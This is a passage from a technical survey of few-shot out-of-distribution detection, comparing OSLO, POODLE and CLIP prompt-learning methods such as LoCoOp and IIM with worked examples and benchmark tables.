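They compared scores based on the averaged network with the same scores on an ordinary one. In its Bayesian version, the entropy score uses averaged probabilities. The nearest-neighbour score compares a query's logits with those of training images, and its class-based version also takes account of how much closer the query is to one class than to the rest. The table gives the average AUROC against four outlier datasets, with 1,000 training images for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10:

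| Score | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbour, class-based | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The Bayesian advantage is large on MNIST and small on CIFAR-10. Some of the advantage on MNIST may come from poor training of the ordinary network, which was also a worse classifier there (88.3% accuracy, against 95.2% for the Bayesian one). An ensemble of ordinary networks would be a fairer baseline, since it would also benefit from averaging, but the comparison doesn't include one.

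Both CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian one used those weights as the centre of its prior distribution. Five thousand images were enough because the network already had features learned from a much larger collection. The result therefore offers little guidance for a specialised camera or a medical scanner, whose images may not resemble anything in ImageNet.

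### What the base classes still decide

All the few-shot methods here depend on the base classes through an encoder trained earlier. They fit something simple to the support set, such as a mean, a covariance or a set of similarities, and rely on the encoder to separate the classes. If the encoder maps two novel classes to the same place, no density or distance computed from its output can distinguish them.

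Classification results for the one-vs-each classifier indicate how much this matters. In 5-way 5-shot tasks on bird species not used in meta-training, it correctly classified 79.1% of queries after meta-training on 100 other bird species, but 57.2% after meta-training on MiniImageNet. Detection may not decline by the same amount, but it relies on the same embedding. More base classes help when they are of the right kind. Iwata and Kumagai found that detection on Omniglot improved steadily with the number of characters used in meta-training.

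Pretraining can hide the dependence. The encoders in the GROOS cross-dataset tests started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they had probably already learned the "held-out" ImageNet classes on which GROOS scored 0.957. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its tests on MiniImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet.

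Recent anomaly detection methods also remove outliers from adaptation more often than from training. *BayPrAnoMeta* (2026) models normal industrial images as a distribution instead of a single prototype and judges new images by their likelihood. It extends the standard combination of prototypical networks and MAML, but that method still trains its outer loop on queries labelled 0 or 1.

Detectors for tabular data go further and train without real data. *FoMo-0D* (2024) pretrains a transformer on synthetic datasets, and at test time it needs only a set of normal records from the user and no gradient steps. According to *FoMo X* (2026), the normal records used in pretraining come from Gaussian mixtures, and the outliers come from the same mixtures with larger variances in some randomly chosen columns. The generator keeps only outliers that fall outside the region containing 90% of normal records.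 The transformer learns to separate the two groups using binary cross-entropy.

This solves the problem of collecting outliers, and no real user's classes can contaminate them. But the developer still has to decide what an outlier looks like, now by choosing a formula. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) uses three families of synthetic data and five types of outlier. The type described above inflates variances five to ten times. A detector trained on that type alone would get few examples resembling a fraudulent payment whose amount, time and recipient are each ordinary but unusual in combination.

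## Using the unlabelled test queries: open-set likelihood optimisation

In the running example, ten of the user's 20 unlabelled queries are real outliers, showing things like hourglasses and dalmatians, though no labels identify them. An inductive method scores each query without using the other 19. A transductive method processes all 20 together, so the unlabelled images can influence the class prototypes and the decision about every query. Centred GROOS is mildly transductive, because it computes the centre of its embedding space partly from the queries.

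### When every query counts as known

If all queries belong to known classes, adding 15 unlabelled lions to the five labelled ones halves the typical error of their average. Theodo's *OSLO*, a plain-language account by one of the inventors of the method below, describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the model assigns each query to the nearest classes, recomputes the prototypes with these provisionally labelled queries included, and repeats.

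An outlier disrupts the loop because the model has to assign it to a known class. Suppose the embedding space is a plane, and a one-shot task has a lion at (0, 0) and a vase at (4, 0). A query at (1, 0) shows another lion and one at (1, 3) shows an hourglass. With half the squared distance in the exponent, the softmax gives both queries a probability of 0.98 for "lion", because moving at right angles to the line between the prototypes doesn't change the probabilities. The lion prototype then moves to (0.66, 0.99), close to the plain average of all three points. Its distance from the hourglass falls from 3.16 to 2.03 and its distance from the lion query rises from 1.00 to 1.05, so the difference between the two distances, which a detector relies on, shrinks by more than half.

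Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, measured the effect on five published transductive classifiers. In 5-way 1-shot tasks on MiniImageNet, all five classified known queries more accurately than SimpleShot, an inductive prototype classifier, reaching up to 70.6% compared with 65.9%. But all five were worse at detecting outliers, with AUROCs from 0.500 to 0.625 compared with 0.650 for SimpleShot's MSP. These methods adjust the classifier as if every query were known, so they become nearly as confident about outliers as about known images.

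It is surprising that accuracy rose at all. Semi-supervised learning also trains on unlabelled images, though it usually adjusts a whole network, and *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) reports that outliers among those images make existing methods worse. Boudiaf and colleagues suspect that few-shot classifiers are less vulnerable because they typically adjust only a linear layer. The usual remedy in semi-supervised learning is to detect likely outliers and reduce their influence on training, and Boudiaf and colleagues' method uses the same idea.

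### A weight for every query

Open-set likelihood optimisation (OSLO) gives each image $i$ an inlier score $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much the image counts. It also gives each image a soft assignment $z_{ik}$ to every known class $k$. The encoder $f$ stays fixed, and the likelihood of an image falls with its distance from the prototype $\mu_k$: $p(x,k;\mu)\propto\exp(-\lVert f(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2/2)$. OSLO then maximises

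$$\sum_{i}\xi_i\sum_{k} z_{ik}\log p(x_i,k;\mu)\;+\;\sum_{i\in Q}\big(\lambda_z H(z_i)+\lambda_\xi H(\xi_i)\big)$$

The left-hand sum covers the support images and the queries. Support images keep their true labels and an inlier score of 1. The right-hand sum covers only the queries $Q$ and favours high entropy $H$. Without this term, every inlier score would become 0 or 1.

If two of the three unknowns are held fixed, the best value of the third has a formula:

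$$\xi_i=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_\xi}\sum_k z_{ik}\log p(x_i,k;\mu)\Big),\qquad z_{ik}\propto p(x_i,k;\mu)^{\xi_i/\lambda_z},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{\sum_i \xi_i z_{ik} f(x_i)}{\sum_i \xi_i z_{ik}}$$

OSLO applies these updates in turn. In the hourglass example, let $\lambda_\xi=\lambda_z=1$ and $\log p = 3 - d^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance to the prototype. Both queries start with an assignment of 0.98 to "lion".

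1. The lion query has a log-likelihood of 2.5 for "lion" and −1.5 for "vase", a weighted average of 2.43, so its inlier score is $\sigma(2.43)=0.92$. The hourglass has −2 and −6, an average of −2.07, and gets 0.11.
2. The inlier scores now enter the assignments as exponents. The lion query stays at 0.98 for "lion", while the hourglass drops to 0.61, much closer to an even split.
3. In the new average for "lion", the support image has a weight of 1, the lion query $0.92\times0.98=0.90$, and the hourglass $0.11\times0.61=0.07$. The prototype moves to (0.49, 0.10).

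The prototype is now 0.52 from the lion query and 2.94 from the hourglass, so the difference between them has grown from 2.16 to 2.42. In the next round, the inlier scores become 0.94 and 0.06. After the last round, OSLO rejects a query if $1-\xi_i$ exceeds a threshold and otherwise assigns it to the class with the largest $z_{ik}$. Like Iwata and Kumagai's density, this score avoids the flaw of the softmax. (The example leaves out one detail. Boudiaf and colleagues subtract the average of the task's features, then rescale features and prototypes to unit length.)

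The 3 in the log-likelihood is arbitrary, because the published formula defines $p$ only up to a constant factor. Without the 3, the log-likelihood can't exceed zero and no query can score above 0.5. The lion and the hourglass would start at 0.36 and 0.006, still in the right order, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject both. The constant from the exact normal density isn't usable either, because in a 640-dimensional embedding it would subtract 588 from the log-likelihood, and with $\lambda_\xi=1$ every score would be practically zero. Since the constant affects where a sensible threshold lies and how strongly the queries influence the prototypes, anyone reproducing OSLO should take it from the code.

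### Gains over judging each query alone

Boudiaf and colleagues used encoders trained by ordinary classification on the base classes. Each test task has five known and five unknown classes with 15 queries from each, which makes 75 known queries and 75 outliers. On MiniImageNet, with a ResNet-12 encoder, the results were:

| Method | Uses the query batch | Accuracy, 1-shot | AUROC, 1-shot | Accuracy, 5-shot | AUROC, 5-shot |
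|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot with MSP | no | 65.9% | 0.650 | 81.7% | 0.706 |
| Nearest neighbour | no | – | 0.709 | – | 0.762 |
| PEELER | no | 65.9% | 0.606 | 80.6% | 0.674 |
| TANE-G | no | 68.1% | 0.724 | 83.1% | 0.799 |
| LaplacianShot | yes | 70.6% | 0.531 | 82.9% | 0.572 |
| TIM | yes | 67.5% | 0.625 | 82.5% | 0.672 |
| OSLO | yes | 71.7% | 0.749 | 83.4% | 0.826 |

The figures for PEELER and TANE-G come from the papers that introduced them. TANE-G generates an extra prototype for outliers from the known ones.

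The nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a query by its distance to the support images, closely resembles the minimum-distance baseline missing from the HyperMix comparison. It beats MSP by more than five points in both settings and needs no outliers or special training. Boudiaf and colleagues combine it with SimpleShot as their "strong baseline". TANE-G does better than this pair on MiniImageNet in their table, so they overstate the result when they say that the pair outperforms all specialised open-set methods in one-shot tests.

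OSLO also improved detection beyond MiniImageNet. Boudiaf and colleagues' supplement gives averages over five scenarios, three of which test an encoder trained on tiered-ImageNet, which is larger than MiniImageNet, on birds, aircraft or fungi. Compared with the strong baseline, OSLO raised the AUROC by 4.1 points with one shot and 7.1 with five. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points with one shot but fell by 0.9 with five. Five-shot accuracy rose on both MiniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet, so the drop comes from the tests on birds, aircraft and fungi. OSLO's updates moved the five-shot prototypes closer to the true class averages even though classification got worse, and Boudiaf and colleagues don't explain why in the supplement.

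An ablation on one-shot MiniImageNet separates the score from the updates. OSLO's first inlier scores, before it had changed any prototype, already had an AUROC of 0.718. Updating the prototypes raised this to 0.749, while the same updates without inlier scores lowered it to 0.650. Accuracy gained more from the updates, rising from 66.6% to 71.7%. Much of OSLO's lead over MSP therefore comes from measuring distance, and the unlabelled queries add about three points. (Even the first scores depend slightly on the queries, through the average that OSLO subtracts.)

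OSLO trains on no outliers, but labelled outliers helped choose its settings. According to the code repository, *few shot open set*, a search on MiniImageNet picked the settings with the best trade-off between accuracy and AUROC. Boudiaf and colleagues then kept these settings for every other dataset and for ten more encoders. On one-shot fungus tasks, OSLO beat the strong baseline with all ten encoders, and the best reached 79% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.81. Some of these encoders were trained on collections as broad as ImageNet-21K, so their training data may have included the fungi.

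OSLO still rejects many known images. With five shots on MiniImageNet, when the threshold catches 90% of outliers, only 67% of the rejected queries are outliers. In a task with 75 outliers and 75 known images, OSLO would reject about 67 outliers and 33 known images, or 44% of the known images.

### The size of the batch and the share of outliers

Every task in the main tests had 150 queries, half of them outliers. Boudiaf and colleagues also varied the number of queries per known class from one to 30 and added an equal number of outliers. With one query per class, OSLO did little better than the inductive baseline, but it was the only transductive method whose detection improved as the number of queries grew.

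They also drew the 75 outliers from all the remaining test classes instead of only five, as Mehta and colleagues do in the running example. OSLO's AUROC fell but was still the highest. In principle, such a change does not affect an inductive detector, because the detector scores each query separately.

The share of outliers among the queries matters more. An earlier paper by largely the same group, *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2022), introduced OSTIM, which adds an output for outliers and encourages the average prediction over the batch to be spread evenly across all outputs. With five known classes there are six outputs, so this amounts to assuming that one query in six is an outlier. OSLO makes no such assumption, but Boudiaf and colleagues chose its settings and measured its performance on tasks with 50% outliers.

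In *EOL*, Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2024) varied the share of outliers. Their method, which Boudiaf also worked on, revises OSTIM by separating two questions: whether a query belongs to a known class, and which class it belongs to. The setting $b$ is the expected share of outliers. On five-shot MiniImageNet tasks with 50% outliers, EOL reached 84.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.872. OSTIM's AUROC on the same test was 0.838, higher than OSLO's 0.826, although Ochal and colleagues say OSLO superseded OSTIM.

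When they averaged over tasks with 20%, 50% and 80% outliers, the AUROC fell to 0.845 for EOL, 0.820 for OSTIM and 0.806 for OSLO. The nearest-neighbour detector stayed at 0.762. EOL's results for the separate shares show where the decline comes from:

| Outliers in the batch | EOL, AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.779 |
| 50% | 0.874 |
| 80% | 0.898 |

With 20% outliers, EOL beats nearest neighbour by less than two points. In many applications outliers are rarer than that, so the benchmark's 50% share probably overstates how useful transductive detection would be. The best value of $b$ was about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three outlier shares, so the user also has to guess how many outliers a batch contains before running the method. Ochal and colleagues suggest estimating $b$ from the batch as future work.

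### Outliers that resemble a known class

OSLO protects its prototypes only from queries that already look unfamiliar. In the example with the lion at (0, 0) and the vase at (4, 0), the batch might contain 15 lions at (0, 0) and 15 wolves at (0, 2). With the same constant, the lions get inlier scores of 0.95 in the first round and the wolves get 0.73. The wolves have nearly as much weight as the lions, so the lion prototype moves to (0, 0.83). It is now 0.83 from the lions and 1.17 from the wolves, and their next scores are 0.93 and 0.91 respectively. OSLO now barely separates the two groups, which were clearly distinct before it used the queries. A lower constant would give the wolves less weight, but it would also give less weight to unusual lions.

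The encoder limits detection even when the prototypes are right. Boudiaf and colleagues computed how often an image from outside a class lies closer to the class's true centre than an image from inside it. For ResNet-12 on MiniImageNet, this happened in 0.9% of comparisons for base classes and 5.6% for novel ones. For aircraft models, with encoders trained on ImageNet, the rate was 17% to 22%. One minus this rate is the AUROC of a detector that knows the exact centre of a single class, so on aircraft such a detector would reach only about 0.8. Detection is harder in practice because the centre must be estimated from five support images, which is much less accurate.

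### When a batch is practical

The main argument for using the queries is that they contain the outliers the system has to reject. A developer doesn't have to predict what the outliers will look like, find a dataset of them, or remove the user's classes from that dataset. OSLO also works with any pretrained encoder, which makes it easy to try. It suits jobs where the images have already been collected and nobody needs an immediate answer, such as sorting a season's photographs of fungi.

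Open-set likelihood optimisation is a poor fit for Theodo's opening example, a hardware shop whose customers upload a photograph of a tool to get its manual. The photographs arrive one at a time, and a customer won't want to wait for 149 others. The shop could compare each new photograph with a stored batch of old ones, but those may contain different unknown tools. The shop could also accept a photograph in one batch and reject the same photograph in another, which would be hard to explain to the customer.

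Some recent transductive work still assumes that there are no outliers. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) defines its unlabelled set as images spread evenly over the known classes. Other papers go beyond rejecting outliers. *Fewshot Novel Category Discovery* (2025) groups images of unknown classes into new categories, and *Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) extends few-shot open-set recognition in the same direction. Grouping would be useful to the shop, since 20 photographs of one unlisted lawn mower suggest a gap in its catalogue. Unlike rejection, though, grouping requires several images of the same unknown class.

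### POODLE: outliers that improve classification

POODLE also uses outliers during adaptation, but it knows in advance which images they are, and it never rejects a query. Le and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and adjust the prototypes $w_k$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\alpha\sum_{x\in P}\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\lVert f(x)-w_k\rVert^2-\beta\sum_{x'\in O}\sum_k p(k\mid x')\,\lVert f(x')-w_k\rVert^2$$

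(a scaling factor omitted). The first term is cross-entropy on the support images. The second pulls prototypes towards the task's own images $P$, and the third pushes them away from the outliers $O$, which are by default 400 images from the base classes. The probabilities act as fixed weights in each step, so an outlier mainly pushes away the prototype of the class the classifier mistakes it for.

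Suppose lion photographs score 1 for both dry grass and a mane, while the outliers mistaken for lions score 1 for grass and 0 for a mane. With Le and colleagues' settings of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, and equal total weight for both groups, the pull and push balance when the prototype equals twice the lion average minus the outlier average. The prototype keeps its grass value of 1 and doubles its mane value to 2. The mane now matters more, which is the correction a classifier needs when all its lion photographs show dry grass.

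This example assumes equal weighting. The sums as printed give the 25 support images a total weight of 25 and the 400 outliers a total weight of 200, so the push from the outliers would dominate and the prototypes could move away without limit. The code presumably averages each sum or relies on stopping after 250 steps.

POODLE also has a transductive version, in which $P$ includes the queries. Le and colleagues treat every query as known, so an unknown query would pull prototypes towards itself, as the hourglass did. Weighting each query by an inlier score like OSLO's might prevent this.

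Le and colleagues found that random points on the unit sphere in the embedding space can replace images as outliers, and that they work surprisingly well when the base and novel classes come from the same dataset. They argue that such points resemble the features of base-class images, because a well-trained encoder spreads its features fairly evenly over the sphere. When the novel classes come from a different dataset, random points no longer help, and POODLE needs outliers from that dataset. These can come from a mixed, unlabelled collection, even if it includes some images of the known classes.

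## Adapting vision-language models: outliers from image regions

POODLE uses photographs of other classes to train a classifier not to treat dry grass as part of a lion. But a photograph of a lion may also contain grass, so a detector can take its outliers from regions of the known-class images instead. Much recent work called "few-shot OOD detection" does this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of web images and their captions.

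Work on adapting vision-language models no longer uses episodes. A developer adapts CLIP to one fixed list of classes, usually the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k, with one to 16 labelled images per class, and the known classes don't change afterwards. With ImageNet-1k, even the one-shot setting uses 1,000 labelled images, compared with 25 in the running example.

### Matching photographs to words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map photographs and phrases into the same space, where a photograph should lie close to a phrase that describes it. A developer can build a classifier without labelled images by writing a prompt such as "a photo of a lion" for each class. The text features then take the place of prototypes. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between a photograph $x$ and the prompt for class $k$, the probability of that class is

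$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP's own value is 0.01.

Two detectors use these probabilities without training and serve as zero-shot baselines. Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the MSP with $\tau$ set to 1. GL-MCM adds the highest class probability in any region of the image, so it can also recognise a known object that fills only a small part of the image.

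Suppose a photograph of a lion has a similarity of 0.30 to "lion" and 0.22 to each of the other four classes in the running example. A photograph of an hourglass has a similarity of 0.24 to "vase" and 0.22 to each of the others. Their MCM scores are 0.213 and 0.203. Both are close to the minimum of 0.2, but the lion correctly scores higher. At this temperature, MCM is almost equal to $(1+s_{\max}-\bar s)/N$, where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over the $N$ classes, so it measures how far the highest similarity is above the average. MCM therefore still has the softmax's flaw, since a photograph with a similarity of 0.20 to one class and 0.12 to each of the others would score the same as the lion.

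Prompt learning adapts CLIP to labelled images. CoOp, the standard method, keeps the class name in the prompt but replaces the words "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors. It trains only these vectors, about 8,000 numbers in total, using cross-entropy. CoOp improves classification, but with one image per class its average AUROC on the usual ImageNet test is 0.902 with the GL-MCM score, slightly below the 0.908 of unadapted CLIP. According to *LoCoOp*, training also pulls the text features towards whatever else appears in the photographs. The feature for "lion" then partly represents grass, so a photograph of an unknown class gets too high a score if it contains grass.

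### LoCoOp: regions that do not fit the label

LoCoOp tries to remove the grass. CLIP's image encoder divides a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 regions and produces a feature for each, which the method compares with the class prompts. If $p_i$ contains the class probabilities for region $i$, and $y$ is the photograph's label, LoCoOp selects the regions

$$J=\{\,i:\ \mathrm{rank}\big(p_i(y)\big)>K\,\}$$

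and trains the learned vectors with

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}-\lambda H(p_j),\qquad j\in J$$

where $H$ is entropy. A region counts as an outlier if its label is not among the $K$ most probable classes, and the loss then pushes its probabilities towards an even spread. For ImageNet, $K$ is 200 and $\lambda$ is 0.25.

Suppose a photograph shows a lion in dry grass, with sky above and a jeep in one corner. LoCoOp treats any of the photograph's 196 regions as an outlier if CLIP does not rank "lion" among the top 200 classes for that region. CLIP ranks "lion" near the top for the lion regions, so they are not outliers. It might rank "lion" 600th for a sky region, which would make that region an outlier. The grass regions may or may not be outliers, because CLIP may associate dry grass with lions closely enough to put "lion" in the top 200. The jeep regions also become outliers,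 although "jeep" is an ImageNet class, because LoCoOp checks only whether a region fits the photograph's own label.

The entropy loss, which PEELER also uses, may limit the damage because its slope almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident. If CLIP is nearly certain that the corner shows a jeep, training hardly changes that prediction. The small slope is useful here, although it was a drawback in PEELER, where the confident outputs were mistakes.

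The method needs very few outliers. With $K$ at 980, it selects about one region per image, yet detection is still much better than with CoOp, which corresponds to a $K$ of 1,000. With $K$ at 0, every region is an outlier, including the lion, and detection gets worse. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as CoOp. (The paper gives a $K$ of 200 for all experiments, but this can't be right for its test with 100 known classes, where no rank exceeds 100 and LoCoOp would be identical to CoOp.)

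Removing the background slightly lowers accuracy, probably because backgrounds such as grass help identify some animals. With 16 images per class, LoCoOp classifies 71.7% of known images correctly, compared with 72.1% for CoOp.

### ID-like prompts: the least similar crops

Bai, Han and colleagues, in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), make outliers from random crops instead of grid regions. They cut 256 crops from each training image and compare each one with a fixed prompt such as "a photo of a lion". The 32 most similar crops become known examples, and the 32 least similar become outliers. With one photograph per ImageNet class, this gives 32,000 of each.

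The outliers from the lion photograph would be mostly crops of sky, grass and the jeep, though some might include the end of the tail. If the lion filled the frame, the 32 outliers would still be taken, but they would show its flank and mane. LoCoOp would select nothing from such a photograph, because every region would fit the label.

The method also learns 100 extra prompts without class names, to which it tries to match the outliers. Let $A$ be the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the known-class prompts and $B$ the same sum over the extra prompts. The loss for a known crop with label $y$ and the loss for an outlier crop are

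$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{A+B},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\log\frac{A}{A+B}$$

A diversity term, the average similarity between pairs of extra prompts, keeps the prompts from becoming copies of one another. The outlier term has a weight of 0.3 and the diversity term a weight of 0.2. At test time, the familiarity score is $A/(A+B)$. The extra prompts provide the "none of these" output that HyperMix lacks.

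Bai and colleagues also consider the usual outlier loss, $-\log\frac{B}{A+B}$, and describe the difference in training as slight, but the two losses weight outliers in opposite ways. If the score $A/(A+B)$ is $q$, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of being known is $q$ for the usual loss and $1-q$ for theirs. For an outlier crop that the model confidently accepts, with $q = 0.99$, the gradient is 0.99 under the usual loss and 0.01 under theirs. Their loss pushes hardest on outliers the model already rejects. It worked better in their experiments, possibly because many of the crops that the model confidently accepts do show the known class.

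### Local-Prompt: crops first, then regions within them

*Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines crops with region features. It makes outliers in a step called negative augmentation. As in the previous method, it ranks random crops by similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a lion", keeps the most similar as known examples and uses the least similar as hard negatives. This prompt describes the whole image and stays fixed. Training adjusts a separate set of prompts, one for each class and 300 negative ones, which the method compares only with regions.

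For a prompt $t$, let $R(t)$ be the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the $k$ regions of a crop that are most similar to it. With $t_i$ for the class prompts and $\hat t_j$ for the negative ones, the losses on known and outlier crops are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}=-\log\frac{R(t_y)}{\sum_i R(t_i)+\sum_j R(\hat t_j)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}=-\log\frac{\sum_j R(\hat t_j)}{\sum_i R(t_i)+\sum_j R(\hat t_j)}$$

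The total loss gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ a weight of 5 and adds a diversity term for the negative prompts.

Suppose one of the least lion-like crops from the photograph shows grass and the tip of the tail. For the "lion" prompt, $R$ uses the regions that match best, which here show the tail. Training therefore pushes the prompt away from the most lion-like part of the crop. That part is a hard outlier if it only resembles a lion, but a false outlier if it belongs to the lion, as the tail does. The loss pushes hardest on outliers that the model confidently accepts, so a false outlier could do more harm here than in LoCoOp.

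The detection score, R-MCM, extends GL-MCM by averaging over the $k$ best matches between regions and classes instead of taking only the best one, and by including the negative prompts in the denominator.

In Zeng and colleagues' ablations, the outliers seem to contribute little. With four images per class, training only on known crops gave an average AUROC of 0.929, well above the 0.908 of zero-shot GL-MCM. Adding the outlier loss raised it to 0.933, and adding the diversity term raised it to 0.935. In another test, random crops gave 0.935 and no augmentation gave 0.933. Blanking out parts of the image or adding noise gave lower scores than no augmentation. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning prompts that suit regions.

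### Four newer methods

*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (AMCN) gets its outliers from words. It creates 50 fixed negative prompts from class names in other datasets and another 50 that start from such names but can change during training. It also learns a separate threshold for each class because some classes' photographs vary more than others'. As printed, the threshold rule is reversed and rejects images that score too high. On images of textures, removing the 50 fixed prompts lowered the one-shot AUROC from 0.899 to 0.857.

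The paper doesn't make clear whether those names came from the test datasets. It says that outlier data are inaccessible during training, but it uses the same symbol for the test outliers and for the datasets that supply the names. If the names did come from the test datasets, the results would measure detection of outliers whose classes the developer already knew.

In *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) start from LoCoOp and argue that tuning on a few images overfits. They add a penalty for moving away from the outputs of unadapted CLIP. The loss is $(1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}+\lambda u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, where $u$ is CLIP's confidence on an image, so the model stays close to CLIP where CLIP is confident and learns more freely elsewhere. They support this with an upper bound on the error that includes the training loss and the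 distance from a general model such as CLIP. Reducing one usually increases the other, so the bound motivates a compromise but doesn't determine the right balance.

*Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fang and Xue, 2026) returns to grid regions because encoding hundreds of crops per image is slow. The method, IIM, ranks the regions by similarity to the label. It uses the top $k$ as known examples and the next $k$ as outliers, which are deliberately close to the class. Its score adds a comparison in the other direction, which checks whether some regions match a class prompt much better than the rest of the image does. In a photograph of a brick wall, all the regions look alike and none stands out, which may explain why IIM does so well on textures.

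Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, use no outliers and no gradient training. They fit a Gaussian process to the support images of each class and another to its text prompts. Each process predicts a value near 1 for queries close to its examples, along with a variance that grows with distance. The score is the MSP multiplied by

$$1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}-\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max}+\sigma^2_{\min}}$$

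where the two variances are the largest and smallest over the classes. A query near one class might have variances between 0.25 and 1, which gives a factor of 1.6. A query far from every class might have variances between 0.9 and 1, which gives 1.05. The factor restores some of the information about distance that the softmax discards. Keeping the classes separate also saves memory. With 16 images in each of 1,000 classes, the kernel matrices for one kind of input contain 256,000 numbers, whereas a single matrix for all the images would contain 256 million.

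### Results on far outliers

Nearly all these methods are tested on the same main benchmark, where the known classes are those of ImageNet-1k and the outliers come from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Texture. FPR95 is the same measure as FPR@90, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. All the results below use the same version of CLIP. The averages are recalculated from the published figures for the four outlier sets, because several printed averages are wrong or leave out SUN.

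| Method | Images per class | AUROC | FPR95 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 0.428 | *LoCoOp* |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 0.908 | 0.356 | *LoCoOp* |
| R-MCM, no negative prompts | 0 | 0.914 | 0.336 | Chen and colleagues |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 1 | 0.923 | 0.335 | *LoCoOp* |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 16 | 0.935 | 0.287 | *LoCoOp* |
| ID-like prompts | 1 | 0.935 | 0.318 | Bai and colleagues |
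| ID-like prompts | 4 | 0.937 | 0.301 | Bai and colleagues |
| Local-Prompt | 4 | 0.935 | 0.277 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Local-Prompt | 16 | 0.936 | 0.283 | Zeng and colleagues |
| AMCN | 1 | 0.934 | 0.285 | *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network* |
| AMCN | 8 | 0.950 | 0.280 | *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network* |
| LoCoOp with penalty, GL-MCM | 1 | 0.920 | 0.312 | Li, Cao and colleagues |
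| LoCoOp with penalty, GL-MCM | 16 | 0.929 | 0.288 | Li, Cao and colleagues |
| IIM | 4 | 0.947 | 0.232 | Chen and colleagues |
| IIM | 16 | 0.953 | 0.214 | Chen and colleagues |
| GP-Adapter | 16 | 0.922 | 0.360 | Saito and colleagues |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 16 | 0.936 | 0.302 | Saito and colleagues |

IIM has the best results, reducing the share of accepted outliers by about a third compared with the best zero-shot score. The other methods have similar results. GP-Adapter alone has a higher FPR95 than zero-shot GL-MCM despite using 16,000 labelled images, though its AUROC is better. With four or fewer images per class, GP-Adapter does about as well as MCM.

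Some of the apparent progress comes from the choice of score. The AMCN paper compares its method with LoCoOp scored by MCM. With GL-MCM and eight images per class, LoCoOp has an FPR95 of 0.282, almost the same as AMCN's 0.280, although AMCN's AUROC is still higher (0.950 against 0.933). Saito and colleagues' LoCoOp baseline is also weaker than the original LoCoOp with GL-MCM, whose 16-shot results are about as good as those of GP-Adapter combined with LoCoOp.

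The penalty that Li, Cao and colleagues add has similarly mixed results. In their rerun, one-shot LoCoOp with GL-MCM had an AUROC of 0.921 (printed as 0.911, which doesn't match its four components) and an FPR95 of 0.345. The penalty lowered the FPR95 to 0.312 but left the AUROC almost unchanged. The largest AUROC gain was on iNaturalist, from 0.945 to 0.963, but unadapted CLIP already reaches 0.967 there, so the penalty seems mainly to restore performance lost in tuning. Their rerun of ID-like prompts also supports the claim of overfitting, since AUROC fell from 0.917 with one image per class to 0.910 with 16.

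Adapting a small part of CLIP works better for detection than fine-tuning all of it. NPOS, which fine-tunes CLIP on the full ImageNet training set with synthetic outliers, classifies 79.4% of known images correctly and has an AUROC of 0.912. LoCoOp, trained on 16 images per class, classifies fewer known images correctly but detects outliers better. More elaborate prompting can be slow. CoCoOp, which generates a new prompt for every image, detects outliers slightly less well than LoCoOp with MCM and takes 149 milliseconds per image instead of 2.6.

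The class list affects the score more than any of these methods does. Chen and colleagues split ImageNet into its first 500 classes, which are mostly animals, and its last 500, which are mostly objects and structures. Zero-shot MCM scores 0.970 on the first half and 0.886 on the second. Scenes such as streets and kitchens contain many of the things in the second half, so it is harder to tell that these scenes belong to none of its classes.

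### Outliers that belong to known classes

Bai and colleagues' method had a one-shot AUROC of 0.911 on SUN, below the 0.926 of zero-shot MCM, and they left SUN out of their main average. They then inspected 400 SUN images and found a problem in the benchmark. They judged that 145 of the images belonged to ImageNet classes, such as tractors, hay and ocean liners.

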